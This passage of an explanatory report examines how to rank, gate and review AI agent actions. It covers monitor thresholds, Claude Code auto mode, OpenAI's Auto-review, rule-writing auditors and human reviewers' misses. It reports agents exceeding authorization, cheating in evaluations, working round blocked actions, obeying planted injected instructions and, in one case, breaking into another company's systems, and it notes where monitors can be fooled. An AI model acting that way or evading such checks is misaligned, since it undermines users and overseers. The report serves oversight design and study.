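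Even the best-performing method mainly improved results at a fixed cut-off. In the largest of the five data collections, its AUC was 0.73, compared with 0.72 for the same learning method on the untreated pool, while a score that combines recall and the false positive rate at a fixed cut-off rose from 0.35 to 0.62. The gain in AUC was larger in some of the other collections, but never more than about 0.05. Someone who works down a ranked list would therefore benefit much less than someone who checks whatever the model flags.

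Herbold's 2018 benchmark compared the cost of using 26 methods with the cost of treating every file as defective, assuming that a missed defect costs 15 times as much as an unnecessary review. Only one method ranked above this trivial policy on this measure, and only in one of the two data collections. If reviewers had time for just 20% of the code, opening the smallest files first would find about a third of the defects, and no cross-project method did significantly better. A method's rank for cost had almost no relation to its rank for accuracy.

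Whether checking everything is worthwhile depends on how common defects are. If a missed defect costs 15 times as much as an unnecessary review, a review is worthwhile when the chance of a defect is above one in 16, or 6.25%. In Herbold's two collections, 34% and 17% of the files were defective, so reviewing all of them was worthwhile. If agents caused harm at the rate of incidents in Meta's test, 0.17%, checking everything would be worthwhile only if a missed harm cost nearly 600 times as much as an unnecessary review.

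Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *How Far We Have Progressed in the Journey*, found that ranking by size alone predicted defects as well as or better than most published cross-project models. They recommend comparing every new model with two simple sorts, largest first and smallest first. For agents, the equivalent would be sorting transcripts by length.

According to Kamei, Fukushima and colleagues, however, a 2012 study by Rahman, Posnett and Devanbu showed that cross-project models perform about as well as local ones once inspection effort is taken into account. This is consistent with the effect of base rates, because a team with a fixed inspection budget doesn't need the borrowed cut-off. It is also compatible with Herbold's result, which came from comparing borrowed models with no model at all rather than with local ones. A team with no history of its own may therefore lose little by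 borrowing a model, but it still has to check that the model does better than sorting by length.

### Models that go out of date

A model can also become less accurate on the project it was trained on as that project changes. In *Are Fix-Inducing Changes a Moving Target?* (2018), McIntosh and Kamei studied 37,524 changes to Qt and OpenStack, two large, fast-moving open-source systems. Within a year of training, the models became considerably worse at ranking changes, and their probabilities became considerably less accurate. The importance of features such as a change's size and its author's experience fluctuated, so a model could overestimate a feature's effect in one period and underestimate it in another. McIntosh and Kamei recommend retraining on recent data.

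Base rates can change even faster. In the data that Sun, Li and Sun examined, 33% of the classes (units of code) in version 3.2 of jEdit, a text editor, were defective, but only 2% in version 4.3. In Xalan, a program for converting documents, the share rose from 15% in version 2.4 to 99% in version 2.7. Some of this change may come from how people recorded defects rather than from the code. Either way, a model that kept its old cut-off would be wrong.

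### New agents, versions, tools and codebases

An agent's developer may replace the underlying model several times a year, and its users may connect new tools at any time. The table gives examples of what could go wrong.

| What changes | Range of features | Meaning of features | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | More or fewer actions per task | Repeated attempts are routine for one agent and a warning sign for another | One agent misbehaves far more often |
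| Model version | Longer sessions | A blocked action used to end the attempt and now starts a search for a way round | Training removes some misbehaviour, while new abilities allow other kinds |
| Tools | One call does the work of twenty | A short command now reaches outside the project | New kinds of harm become possible |
| Codebase | Longer files, more folders | A folder called "data" holds test cases in one project and customer records in another | More sensitive material is within reach |

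New tools cause an extra problem, because a model has no weight for a tool that was missing from its training data. In a logistic regression with one yes-or-no feature per tool, a call to an unknown tool scores zero on all of them, so it gets the same risk score as the omitted or "other" category, which may be low. A team would be safer treating unknown tools as high-risk until it has some results for them.

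There is little direct evidence on how badly these problems affect agents, but the model that predicted review effort for pull requests performed better on a new agent than on new repositories.

Government testers already run monitors across many models. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used a language model to find cheating in transcripts of its evaluations, meaning cases where a model went outside the permitted scope or broke an explicit rule. It estimated how often the monitor missed cheating using examples that people had identified, and it treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency, did a similar analysis in which people confirmed every reported case of successful cheating. It warns that its figures show what its current tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model.

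A monitor may miss more cheating by one agent than by another. Suppose two agents both cheat in 10% of runs, and the monitor catches 90% of the first agent's cheating but only 45% of the second's. The measured rates would be 9% and 4.5%, so the second agent would appear to cheat half as often as the first. A single miss rate for all agents combined would not reveal this difference, so testers need to estimate the miss rate for each agent separately.

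### What different cheating rates do to a fixed threshold

If one agent cheats far more often than another, the same threshold will give very different results for the two.

In the invented example below, a team applies a monitor with the same threshold to 1,000 runs from each of five agents. The monitor has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% for every agent.

| Agent | Cheating rate | Runs flagged | Flagged runs with cheating | Cheating runs missed |
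|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 114 | 14% | 4 |
| B | 5% | 135 | 30% | 10 |
| C | 20% | 240 | 67% | 40 |
| D | 40% | 380 | 84% | 80 |
| E | 60% | 520 | 92% | 120 |

A team that set its threshold for agent A would have planned for about 114 inspections. If it switched to agent E, it would face more than four times as many, and reviewers who could do only the planned number would leave almost four-fifths of the flagged runs uninspected. The team also could no longer assume that unflagged runs are safe, because the share of them that contain cheating would rise from about one in 220 to one in four.

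If only the base rate has changed, a simple formula corrects the probabilities. It uses odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not:

new odds = old odds × (odds of cheating for the new agent / odds of cheating for the old agent)

Suppose the monitor gives a run by agent A a 10% chance of containing cheating, which is odds of 0.11. The overall odds of cheating are about 0.02 for agent A and 1.5 for agent E, roughly 74 times as high. A run by agent E with the same features would therefore have odds of about 8, or an 89% chance of cheating.

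The formula multiplies every run's odds by the same number, so it cannot change the order of one agent's runs. It also can't correct a feature whose meaning has changed. And an agent may cheat more or less often in test scenarios than in ordinary use, so a team should measure the rate in its own work before putting it into the formula. (If that rate turned out to be anywhere near 60%, the sensible response would be to stop using the agent for the job.)

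### Checking a score before relying on it

A team can check with fairly little effort whether a ranking still works for a new agent. The team should keep the risk model unchanged during the check and decide beforehand what result would be good enough.

1. **Compare the features.** Collect a few hundred transcripts from the new agent, which need no labels, and compare the median and range of each feature with the training data. If many values lie outside the old range, as file lengths in Gimp would for Columba's model, retrain or align the data before going further. List any tools that the model has never seen.

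2. **Collect harmful examples.** Real ones are scarce. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026), a public catalogue of cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, contains 44 for all agents together. Most teams will have to stage their own, using the new agent, the new tools and the kind of work it will really do. Ten examples are too few. If the ranking catches 8 of 10, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 94%. With 35 caught out of 44, the range narrows to about 65% to 89%.

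3. **See how many the budget would reach.** Rank the agent's ordinary transcripts, go down the list until the inspection budget runs out, and note the score at that point. Then count how many of the harmful examples score higher. Do the same for a list sorted by length and for the old agent. Suppose 28 of 40 harmful examples made the cut for the old agent, but only 14 of 40 do for the new one, and sorting by length catches 15. The ranking has stopped being useful, even though it still beats random selection.

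4. **Look for reversed features.** For each important feature, check whether harmful examples still tend to have higher values than ordinary transcripts, if they did before. Staged examples can mislead here if they are more blatant than ordinary misbehaviour.

5. **Estimate the base rate.** Inspect some ordinary transcripts chosen at random. If 300 contain no harm, the true rate is probably below 1%, but it could still be several times the 0.17% in Meta's test. Use the estimate to correct the probabilities, and set the new threshold by what the budget allows.

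6. **Repeat the check after every change.** A new model version, tool or codebase is reason enough. Developers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so the team should also compare the features every few weeks and rerun the staged examples if they have moved.

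## Passing items from cheap checks to costly ones

Most systems that now supervise agents use several checks, ordered from cheapest to most expensive. Fixed rules screen every action, and a fast model judges whatever the rules cannot settle. A slower model, which reasons before it answers, examines what the fast model flags, and a person reviews the few actions that remain. Every check before the last is a gate, which sorts actions into only two ranks, those it clears without further review and those it sends to a more expensive check.

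### How losses add up

In the invented example below, agents take 100,000 actions, 100 of them harmful. The rules send on 95% of the harmful actions, and each later automatic check sends on 90% of the harmful actions it receives. Every automatic check also sends on 10% of the harmless actions it receives. The person confirms 90% of the harmful actions that reach them.

| Check | Harmful actions received | Harmful actions sent on | Harmless actions received | Harmless actions sent on |
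|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 100 | 95 | 99,900 | 9,990 |
| Fast model | 95 | 86 | 9,990 | 999 |
| Reasoning model | 86 | 77 | 999 | 100 |
| Person | 77 | 69 confirmed | 100 | 0 |

The person reads 177 actions instead of 100,000. Each check misses at most a tenth of the harmful actions it receives, but the system as a whole misses 31 of the 100. Even a perfect reviewer would catch only 77, because the earlier checks miss the other 23.

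Early checks should therefore send on actions more readily than late ones. Suppose the team adjusts the fast model to send on 98% of the harmful actions and 20% of the harmless ones. The system then catches 75 harmful actions instead of 69, but the reasoning model has to read about 2,090 actions instead of 1,085, and the person 284 instead of 177.

To measure its total recall, a team needs to run known harmful examples through the whole system. Testing each check separately and multiplying the results can give the wrong figure, because two models may tend to miss the same actions. If they do, many of the harmful actions that the fast model clears would have got past the reasoning model anyway, so adding the fast model lowers recall less than the multiplication suggests.

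### Anthropic's auto mode

Claude Code normally asks its user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an alternative, in which a model makes most of these decisions. In the 2026 version, an action passes through up to three tiers:

1. **Safe tools and user settings.** Auto mode allows tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and any commands that the user has chosen to allow always. It suspends the broadest of these permissions, such as one for running any shell command, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would skip the later checks.
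2. **Edits inside the project.** Auto mode allows these too, since the user can review them through version control.
3. **Everything else.** A classifier, which is a model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) with instructions to allow or block, judges shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project before they run.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it blocks the action, the same model processes the same input again and reasons step by step before deciding. The input consists of the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, which might lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the tools' outputs, which might contain instructions planted by an attacker. Including the explanations and outputs made the classifier worse at catching unauthorized actions. With the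 tool calls alone, it missed the fewest unauthorized actions but blocked things that users had clearly asked for.

Letting an early step through is less dangerous when the harm depends on a later step that gets a stricter check. In the tax example from the start of the report, the first tier would let the agent open the file of production passwords, because reading a file changes nothing. But the agent would have to run a command to look up customers' orders, and the classifier would receive that command along with a record that the agent had opened the password file.

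Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on two sets of dangerous actions. One set has 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, in which the agent tried to help but went further than the user had authorized. The other has 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data to outsiders.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
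|---|---|---|---|
| Quick verdict alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick verdict, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The quick verdict blocks about 850 of every 10,000 harmless actions. Only these need reasoning, which reduces the number wrongly blocked to 40. If reasoning took ten times as much compute as a quick verdict, the average compute per action would be 1 + 0.085 × 10 = 1.85 times that of a quick verdict, compared with 10 times for reasoning about everything. But adding the reasoning stage can only lower recall, because it may clear harmful actions that the quick verdict blocked and never sees the ones it allowed.

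The 17% is about 9 of the 52 cases. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The set also leaves out any overeager actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

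When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. The system stops and alerts the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. If no user is available, it ends the session. Anthropic considers the system a large improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all the prompts, but arguably a step backwards for those who check every action carefully.

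### A million actions

When dangerous actions are rare, even a false positive rate of 0.4% produces many false alarms for each dangerous action caught. Suppose the classifier checks a million actions, of which 100 are dangerous. With a recall of 83%, it flags 83 of them. It also flags 0.4% of the 999,900 safe actions, which is about 4,000, so only about one flag in 49 is correct.

| | Dangerous actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
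|---|---|---|---|
| Quick verdict alone | 93 | 85,000 | 0.1% |
| Quick verdict, then reasoning | 83 | 4,000 | 2% |

The reasoning stage removes about 81,000 false flags but also discards ten dangerous actions. Having a person review those false flags at three minutes each would take 4,050 hours, or about 400 hours for each of the ten dangerous actions. Few teams would spend that long to catch an unwanted file deletion, though some might to protect a production database.

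The remaining 4,000 false flags would take a person 200 hours to review, or five working weeks. This number is acceptable in auto mode because a false flag usually just makes the agent retry. A system that sent every flag to a person would need another check first. If that check dismissed 95% of the false flags and kept 90% of the correct ones, the person would see about 275 flags, 75 of them correct.

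### A sandbox as the gate

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system, called Auto-review, for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Its gate is a sandbox, a restricted environment in which Codex can read files, edit certain folders and run local commands. Codex has to request permission for anything outside the sandbox, such as connecting to a website. In Auto-review mode, a separate model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, approves or denies these requests based on what the user wants and how much harm the action could do.

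An illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use covers 10,000 actions. Codex took 9,280 of them inside the sandbox without Auto-review. Auto-review checked the other 720, approving 713 and denying 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

A sandbox has the advantage of limiting what an action can do, as well as determining whether a model reviews it. If a keyword rule clears a harmful command, the command runs without restriction. Inside a sandbox, it can damage only what the sandbox lets it reach, though that may include the user's project.

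Trębacz and colleagues measured recall on artificial cases because dangerous actions were too rare in real traffic. Auto-review denied 90.3% of the overeager actions. It also denied 99.3% of actions in tests where planted instructions prompted the agent to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload files. Adding tests of destructive deletion and data tampering reduced that figure to 90.2%, although the researchers often agreed that the extra cases it allowed were not serious. Auto-review rejected at least one action in 96.1% of a separate set of difficult transcripts.

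These figures look better than Anthropic's 83%, but Anthropic's overeager cases were real, while OpenAI's were artificial. On artificial cases, Anthropic's classifier caught 94%. The snapshot doesn't settle the comparison either, because it gives the number of denials but not how many were justified. Even if all seven denials were mistakes, they would be only 1% of the reviewed actions, but it is also unknown how many of the 713 approvals were wrong.

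Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security. Human and automated testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and it does not monitor what an agent does inside the sandbox. They also advise against relying on it when a model deliberately hides its intentions.

### Letting a model write the gate's rules

People wrote the rules for both of these gates. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) had a language model write theirs. Some rules match a single action, such as a certain kind of shell command, and others match a sequence, such as an agent reading sensitive data and later sending something out. If an action matches a rule, a second model, the auditor, examines the action and the agent's recent history before the action runs.

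The system starts with one broad rule, which sends on every action that could change something or send information out, and with general instructions for the auditor. In each of five rounds, the rule-writing model studies harmful runs that the system missed and harmless ones that it flagged, then proposes new rules and instructions. The system keeps them only if they raise this score:

J = recall − false positive rate − 0.1 × (tokens per run / tokens per run at the start)

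Here recall and the false positive rate refer to whole runs. Halving the original token cost counts as much as raising recall by five percentage points. J rose from 0.325 to 0.829 over the five rounds, while recall on the tuning data doubled to 95%.

This formula suits the tuning data, which had 40 harmful and 40 harmless runs, much better than it suits ordinary work. If 100 of a million runs were harmful, one more percentage point of recall would catch one more harmful run, while one more point on the false positive rate would add about 10,000 false flags. J gives these two changes equal weight, so a team that expected harm to be rare would have to weight the false positive rate far more heavily.

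The researchers tested the system on 149 recorded runs from *OpenAgentSafety*, a benchmark of workplace tasks. Of these runs, 81 were harmful. The agents were older models, such as GPT-4o.

| | Recall | False positive rate | Actions audited per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Gate before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
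| Gate after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned system used 69% fewer tokens than auditing every action and caught 59 harmful runs instead of 66. Full auditing caught ten that the tuned system missed, so the tuned system must have caught three that full auditing missed. In five of the ten, the gate cleared the action that mattered, either because no rule covered it or because the log recorded too little about it. In the other five, the auditor examined the right actions but judged them too mildly. Better rules could therefore have caught at most five of the ten.

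Before tuning, the gate sent more than 80% of actions to the auditor, but this caught fewer than half as many harmful runs as full auditing. Much of the later improvement therefore probably came from better instructions for the auditor rather than better selection of actions, unless most of the evidence was in the few actions the gate cleared.

The token budget determines whether the saving is worth the lost recall. The tokens needed to audit every action in 1,000 runs would cover about 3,270 runs with the tuned gate. If one run in 100 were harmful, full auditing of the 1,000 runs would catch about 8 harmful runs, and gated auditing of the 3,270 would catch about 24. A team with enough tokens to audit every action in all 3,270 runs would catch about 27.

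The false positive rate varied much more than the saving. It was 7.5% (3 of 40 runs) on the tuning data, 24.2% (8 of 33) on a separate validation set and 5.9% (4 of 68) in the final test. The samples are small, but the gap between the validation and test rates is probably too big to be luck. Unfamiliar tasks cannot explain it, because most of the validation tasks had also appeared in the tuning data, while all the test tasks were new.

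Part of the cause was a rule that flagged a run once the auditor had called three of its actions "suspicious". The rule produced five false alarms and two correct detections in the validation set, and one false alarm and eight correct detections in the final test. A team that planned its reviewers' hours around the tuning result could have had three times as many false alarms as it expected.

Recall also depended on how Zhang and colleagues counted refusals. The auditor was a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and its provider's safety filter sometimes refused a request because the transcript contained harmful material. The researchers counted each refusal as a detection, and 14 of the tuned system's 59 detections came only from refusals. Without them, its recall could be as low as 55.6%, compared with 64.2% for auditing every action. Counting refusals as detections is sensible in practice,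 but it reveals little about how well the auditor can judge transcripts.

### Placing checks among several agents

When agents work together, one can build on another's mistake, so a team also has to decide where in the chain to check. *BRA-Audit* weights each agent's output by the number of rounds since that agent's last audit, multiplied by the number of outputs that depend on this output, including itself. It then places each check where doing so removes the most unchecked weight from later agents' work.

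Suppose four agents work in sequence, each using the previous agent's output, and an auditor checked all of them in the last round. Their outputs have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. A check covers every output up to that point, so its benefit is the total weight of those outputs multiplied by the number of agents still to come.

| Check placed after | Weight so far | Agents still to come | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
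| Agent 1 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Agent 2 | 7 | 2 | 14 |
| Agent 3 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Agent 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

With one check available, the scheduler places it after agent 2. A check after agent 1 would protect more agents but cover less work, and one after agent 4 would come too late to protect anyone. If agent 3 had gone four rounds without an audit, its weight would rise from 2 to 8. The benefit of a check after agent 3 would then be 15, and the check would move there. (The system always checks the final result in the last round, whatever the formula gives.)

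In the experiments, a fifth of the agents had instructions to insert false claims and other errors. The table shows scores on logic questions and on a task in which agents develop research ideas together, when the system checked 40% of the possible points.

| | Logic questions | Research task |
|---|---|---|
| No faulty agents | 0.920 | 0.897 |
| Faulty agents, no checks | 0.393 | 0.377 |
| Faulty agents, checks at random points | 0.820 | 0.821 |
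| Faulty agents, checks placed by the formula | 0.860 | 0.902 |

Having checks mattered far more than where they were placed. Random placement recovered more than 80% of the lost score on both tasks, for almost the same number of tokens. On the logic questions, the formula gained a further 0.04, or six questions out of 150.

More checking also produced more false alarms. When no agent was faulty, checking 20% of the points caused none. At 40%, the system wrongly intervened in about 5% of the logic questions and 6% of the research tasks. When it checked every point, these figures rose to 12% and 16%. Each check can raise a false alarm, so a team that checks everything needs a more accurate auditor than one that checks selectively.

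### Having a model read everything

The alternative to a gate is to have a strong model read all of an agent's work. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI used GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most powerful model, to monitor about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The monitor had access to the full record of each session, including the agent's written reasoning. OpenAI sent the more serious cases to people within 30 minutes. The remaining 0.1% of traffic came mostly from custom or local set-ups that the system did not yet cover.

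When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it extended this monitoring to all external use of the model with tools, at what its *Safety overview* (2026) calls "significant compute cost". *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the extra computing at about 20% for a system that applies classifiers to the model's internal activity at every token. The system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, which is fast enough to limit a long-running attack but too slow to stop a single deletion.

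Monitoring nearly all of one kind of traffic still misses everything else. During a test in July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Constantin, OpenAI was not monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. The decision about which models to monitor acted as a gate, so none of this model's actions reached the later checks. OpenAI now requires the new monitoring for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on all its most capable models.

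Even with such wide coverage, the monitoring has stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes (small classifiers that use a model's internal activity), followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and a human response. A system like this can run its least resource-intensive check on everything, but it still has to decide which cases deserve the more intensive ones.

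Reading everything avoids losing harmful items at the first check, but the reader can still miss some. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, auditing every action still missed 15 of the 81 harmful runs. Someone must also follow up on each flag. Suppose a company's agents produce 100,000 transcripts a day, each 50,000 tokens long. At the earlier assumed price of 15 cents each, a model could read them all for $15,000. If it flagged 2% of them and a person spent ten minutes on each, the follow-up would take 333 hours a day, enough to occupy about 42 full-time reviewers.

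A cheaper model would reduce the $15,000 bill but not the 333 hours of review. With ten reviewers instead of 42, the company could review only 480 of the 2,000 flagged transcripts, so it would have to rank the transcripts by how much harm each hour of inspection is likely to prevent.

One way to reduce the load on central reviewers is to have users do the review, as OpenAI does when its monitor pauses a long-running session. OpenAI made the first version of that monitor deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less often. Users know the task better than a central reviewer would, but they also want it finished and are prone to approval fatigue.

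Better-behaved agents also trigger fewer flags. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. But if real misbehaviour falls faster than false alarms, reviewers will spend a growing share of their time on sessions where nothing went wrong.

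## What the inspector catches

Sending a harmful action to a reviewer prevents harm only if the reviewer notices the problem. The invented chain of checks caught 69 of 100 harmful actions with a reviewer who confirmed 90% of those they received. With a reviewer who stopped only 13.6%, it would catch about 10. Better ranking can't make up for this, because even if it sent that reviewer every harmful action, they would stop only about as many as an inspector who received 15% of them and stopped 89% of those.

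Both percentages come from an experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which compared people with the classifier that approves or blocks actions in auto mode.

### One dangerous command per session

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it was harmless because only the text of the prompt had changed. Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier.

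The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier stopped 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers stopped 6 that the classifier allowed. The other cells of the table follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
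| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier blocked 937 commands and missed 116. Adding the testers would have raised the number stopped to only 943, because they stopped 5% of the commands the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If the two had missed commands independently, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116, so the commands the classifier missed were evidently harder for people to catch too.

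Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Fatigue is a plausible reason, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether it chose each command's position at random. If it did not, the testers who reached 50 prompts may include more people who clicked quickly from the start.

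The artificial project could have biased the result in either direction. Testers had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than developers working on their own code. But they also knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were obviously dangerous, so ordinary users facing subtler dangers might miss even more. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and published the results when it made that product the default. The comparison covers only recall, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Overblocking probably doesn't explain this classifier's score, since it blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's earlier test, but a false positive rate from the same experiment would have shown whether it does.

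Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. A model graded how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. The agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, and people doing riskier work may prefer to approve each step. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

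### Prompts and plans

Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic takes the low rejection rate for permission prompts as a sign that many people click through by habit.

The approval rate alone is weak evidence of that. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who rejected only dangerous commands would approve 99.9%. The 39% doesn't prove that people read plans carefully either, since a user may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach. A plan is still easier to judge, because the user can compare it with what they wanted. To judge a single command, they first have to work out why the agent proposed it.

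Many users let some commands run without reviewing them. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. When a command runs without a prompt, the user has no chance to catch the harm in time.

### An extra reviewer for Meta's riskiest changes

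Meta tested whether more review helps. Over five weeks, Paraspatki and colleagues randomly divided 15,794 diffs, all from the riskiest 5% by Diff Risk Score, into two groups. One group got the usual review. In the other, the system assigned an additional reviewer and warned authors who tried to land a diff without approval from that person or another highly recommended reviewer. Authors could dismiss the warning by giving a reason.

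Engineers complained that the extra reviewer was often the wrong person, so Meta built a new recommender that favoured people with recent experience of the files and the author. A second trial compared the old and new recommenders on 5,372 diffs over two weeks. The table shows relative changes, so if 40% of diffs had ended below the risk threshold under the usual review, about 44% would have with the extra reviewer.

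| | Extra reviewer and warning, compared with usual review | New recommender, compared with old |
|---|---|---|
| Diffs that authors abandoned | +13% | No significant change |
| Diffs ending below the risk threshold | +9.56% | No significant change |
| Comments | +6.2% | No significant change |
| Time reviewers spent reading | +1.0% | +10.8% |
| Rejections | No significant change | No significant change |
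| Time from submission to landing | +0.45% | No significant change |

Reviewers in the first trial did not reject more diffs, but Paraspatki and colleagues suggest that the reviewers' comments led authors to withdraw changes themselves. The extra reviewer added little time, but also little reading. In the second trial, the recommended reviewers commented 9.9% more and accepted 7.8% more diffs, yet the share of diffs ending below the risk threshold did not change significantly.

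A lower score does not prove that a diff is safer. The score is a model's prediction from the code and its description, and authors had a reason to get it below the threshold. Fixing a bug lowers both the score and the real risk, but rewriting the test plan might lower the score and leave the bug in place. Paraspatki and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement in scores may not mean fewer incidents.

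The trial was too small to reliably detect a small fall in incidents. In Meta's earlier test, about 0.9% of the riskiest 5% of diffs caused an incident. At that rate, each half of the trial would have had about 70 incidents, enough to reliably detect a fall of roughly 40% but not 10%. Detecting a 10% fall would take about 170,000 diffs in each half, or two years at the pace of the first trial.

### Why people miss rare things

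People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searched pictures somewhat like baggage X-rays. They missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more reluctant to report one, but there was no significant effect on their ability to tell targets from other things.

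An invented example shows how this reluctance increases misses. Suppose a reviewer's level of suspicion follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for harmless items and 2 for harmful ones. A reviewer who objects whenever the level exceeds 1 misses 16% of harmful items and wrongly objects to 16% of harmless ones. If harm is rare and the reviewer objects only above 1.5, misses rise to 31% and false alarms fall to 7%. The reviewer's AUC is 0.92 either way, because the levels of suspicion have not changed.

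Boredom may explain much of the effect. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays. After a quarter of the searches, they asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when the letter was rare.

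In fast searches, some misses happen because the searcher presses the wrong key. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, asked 20 people to look for tools among pictures of everyday objects, and let half of them press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Pictures containing a tool | Missed without corrections | Missed with corrections |
|---|---|---|
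| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Many people had noticed the tool but had already answered "absent". They averaged less than three seconds per picture. Radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, so Fleck and Mitroff doubted that rarity caused many of the radiologists' misses.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, then tested radiologists at work. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 normal ones to a hospital's screening queue, slowly enough that cancers still made up only about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 added cancers (30%). Later, six of them read all 100 cases in one session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The settings also differed in that the radiologists knew the second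 was an experiment, but one would expect them to take more care when they believed the patients were real.

### From X-rays to transcripts

Approval prompts resemble the fast searches, because users decide quickly and nearly always give the same answer. A short delay between approval and execution, with a button to cancel, might therefore let users catch some slips, but it would not help those who never read the command.

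Reading a transcript takes minutes and is more like reading a mammogram, and the clinical results suggest that slow, expert reading does not reliably prevent the effect. The effect also occurs with text. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, gave people 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks, and the attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate.

Each kind of harm may have its own prevalence effect. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item in luggage. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Reviewers of agents' work might get good at noticing leaked passwords but stay bad at noticing a harm that comes up once a year.

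The effect may be smaller with transcripts. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect when people were told after every search whether they were right, and transcript reviewers rarely get that feedback. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, possibly because null results went unpublished. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no rise in misses for rarer targets, perhaps because its task was easy. But Anthropic's testers approved commands that should have been easy to recognize as dangerous. People searching for a letter also know exactly what they are looking for, while a transcript reviewer has to judge what the user authorized, so some reviewers will see the harmful step and misunderstand it, however common harm is.

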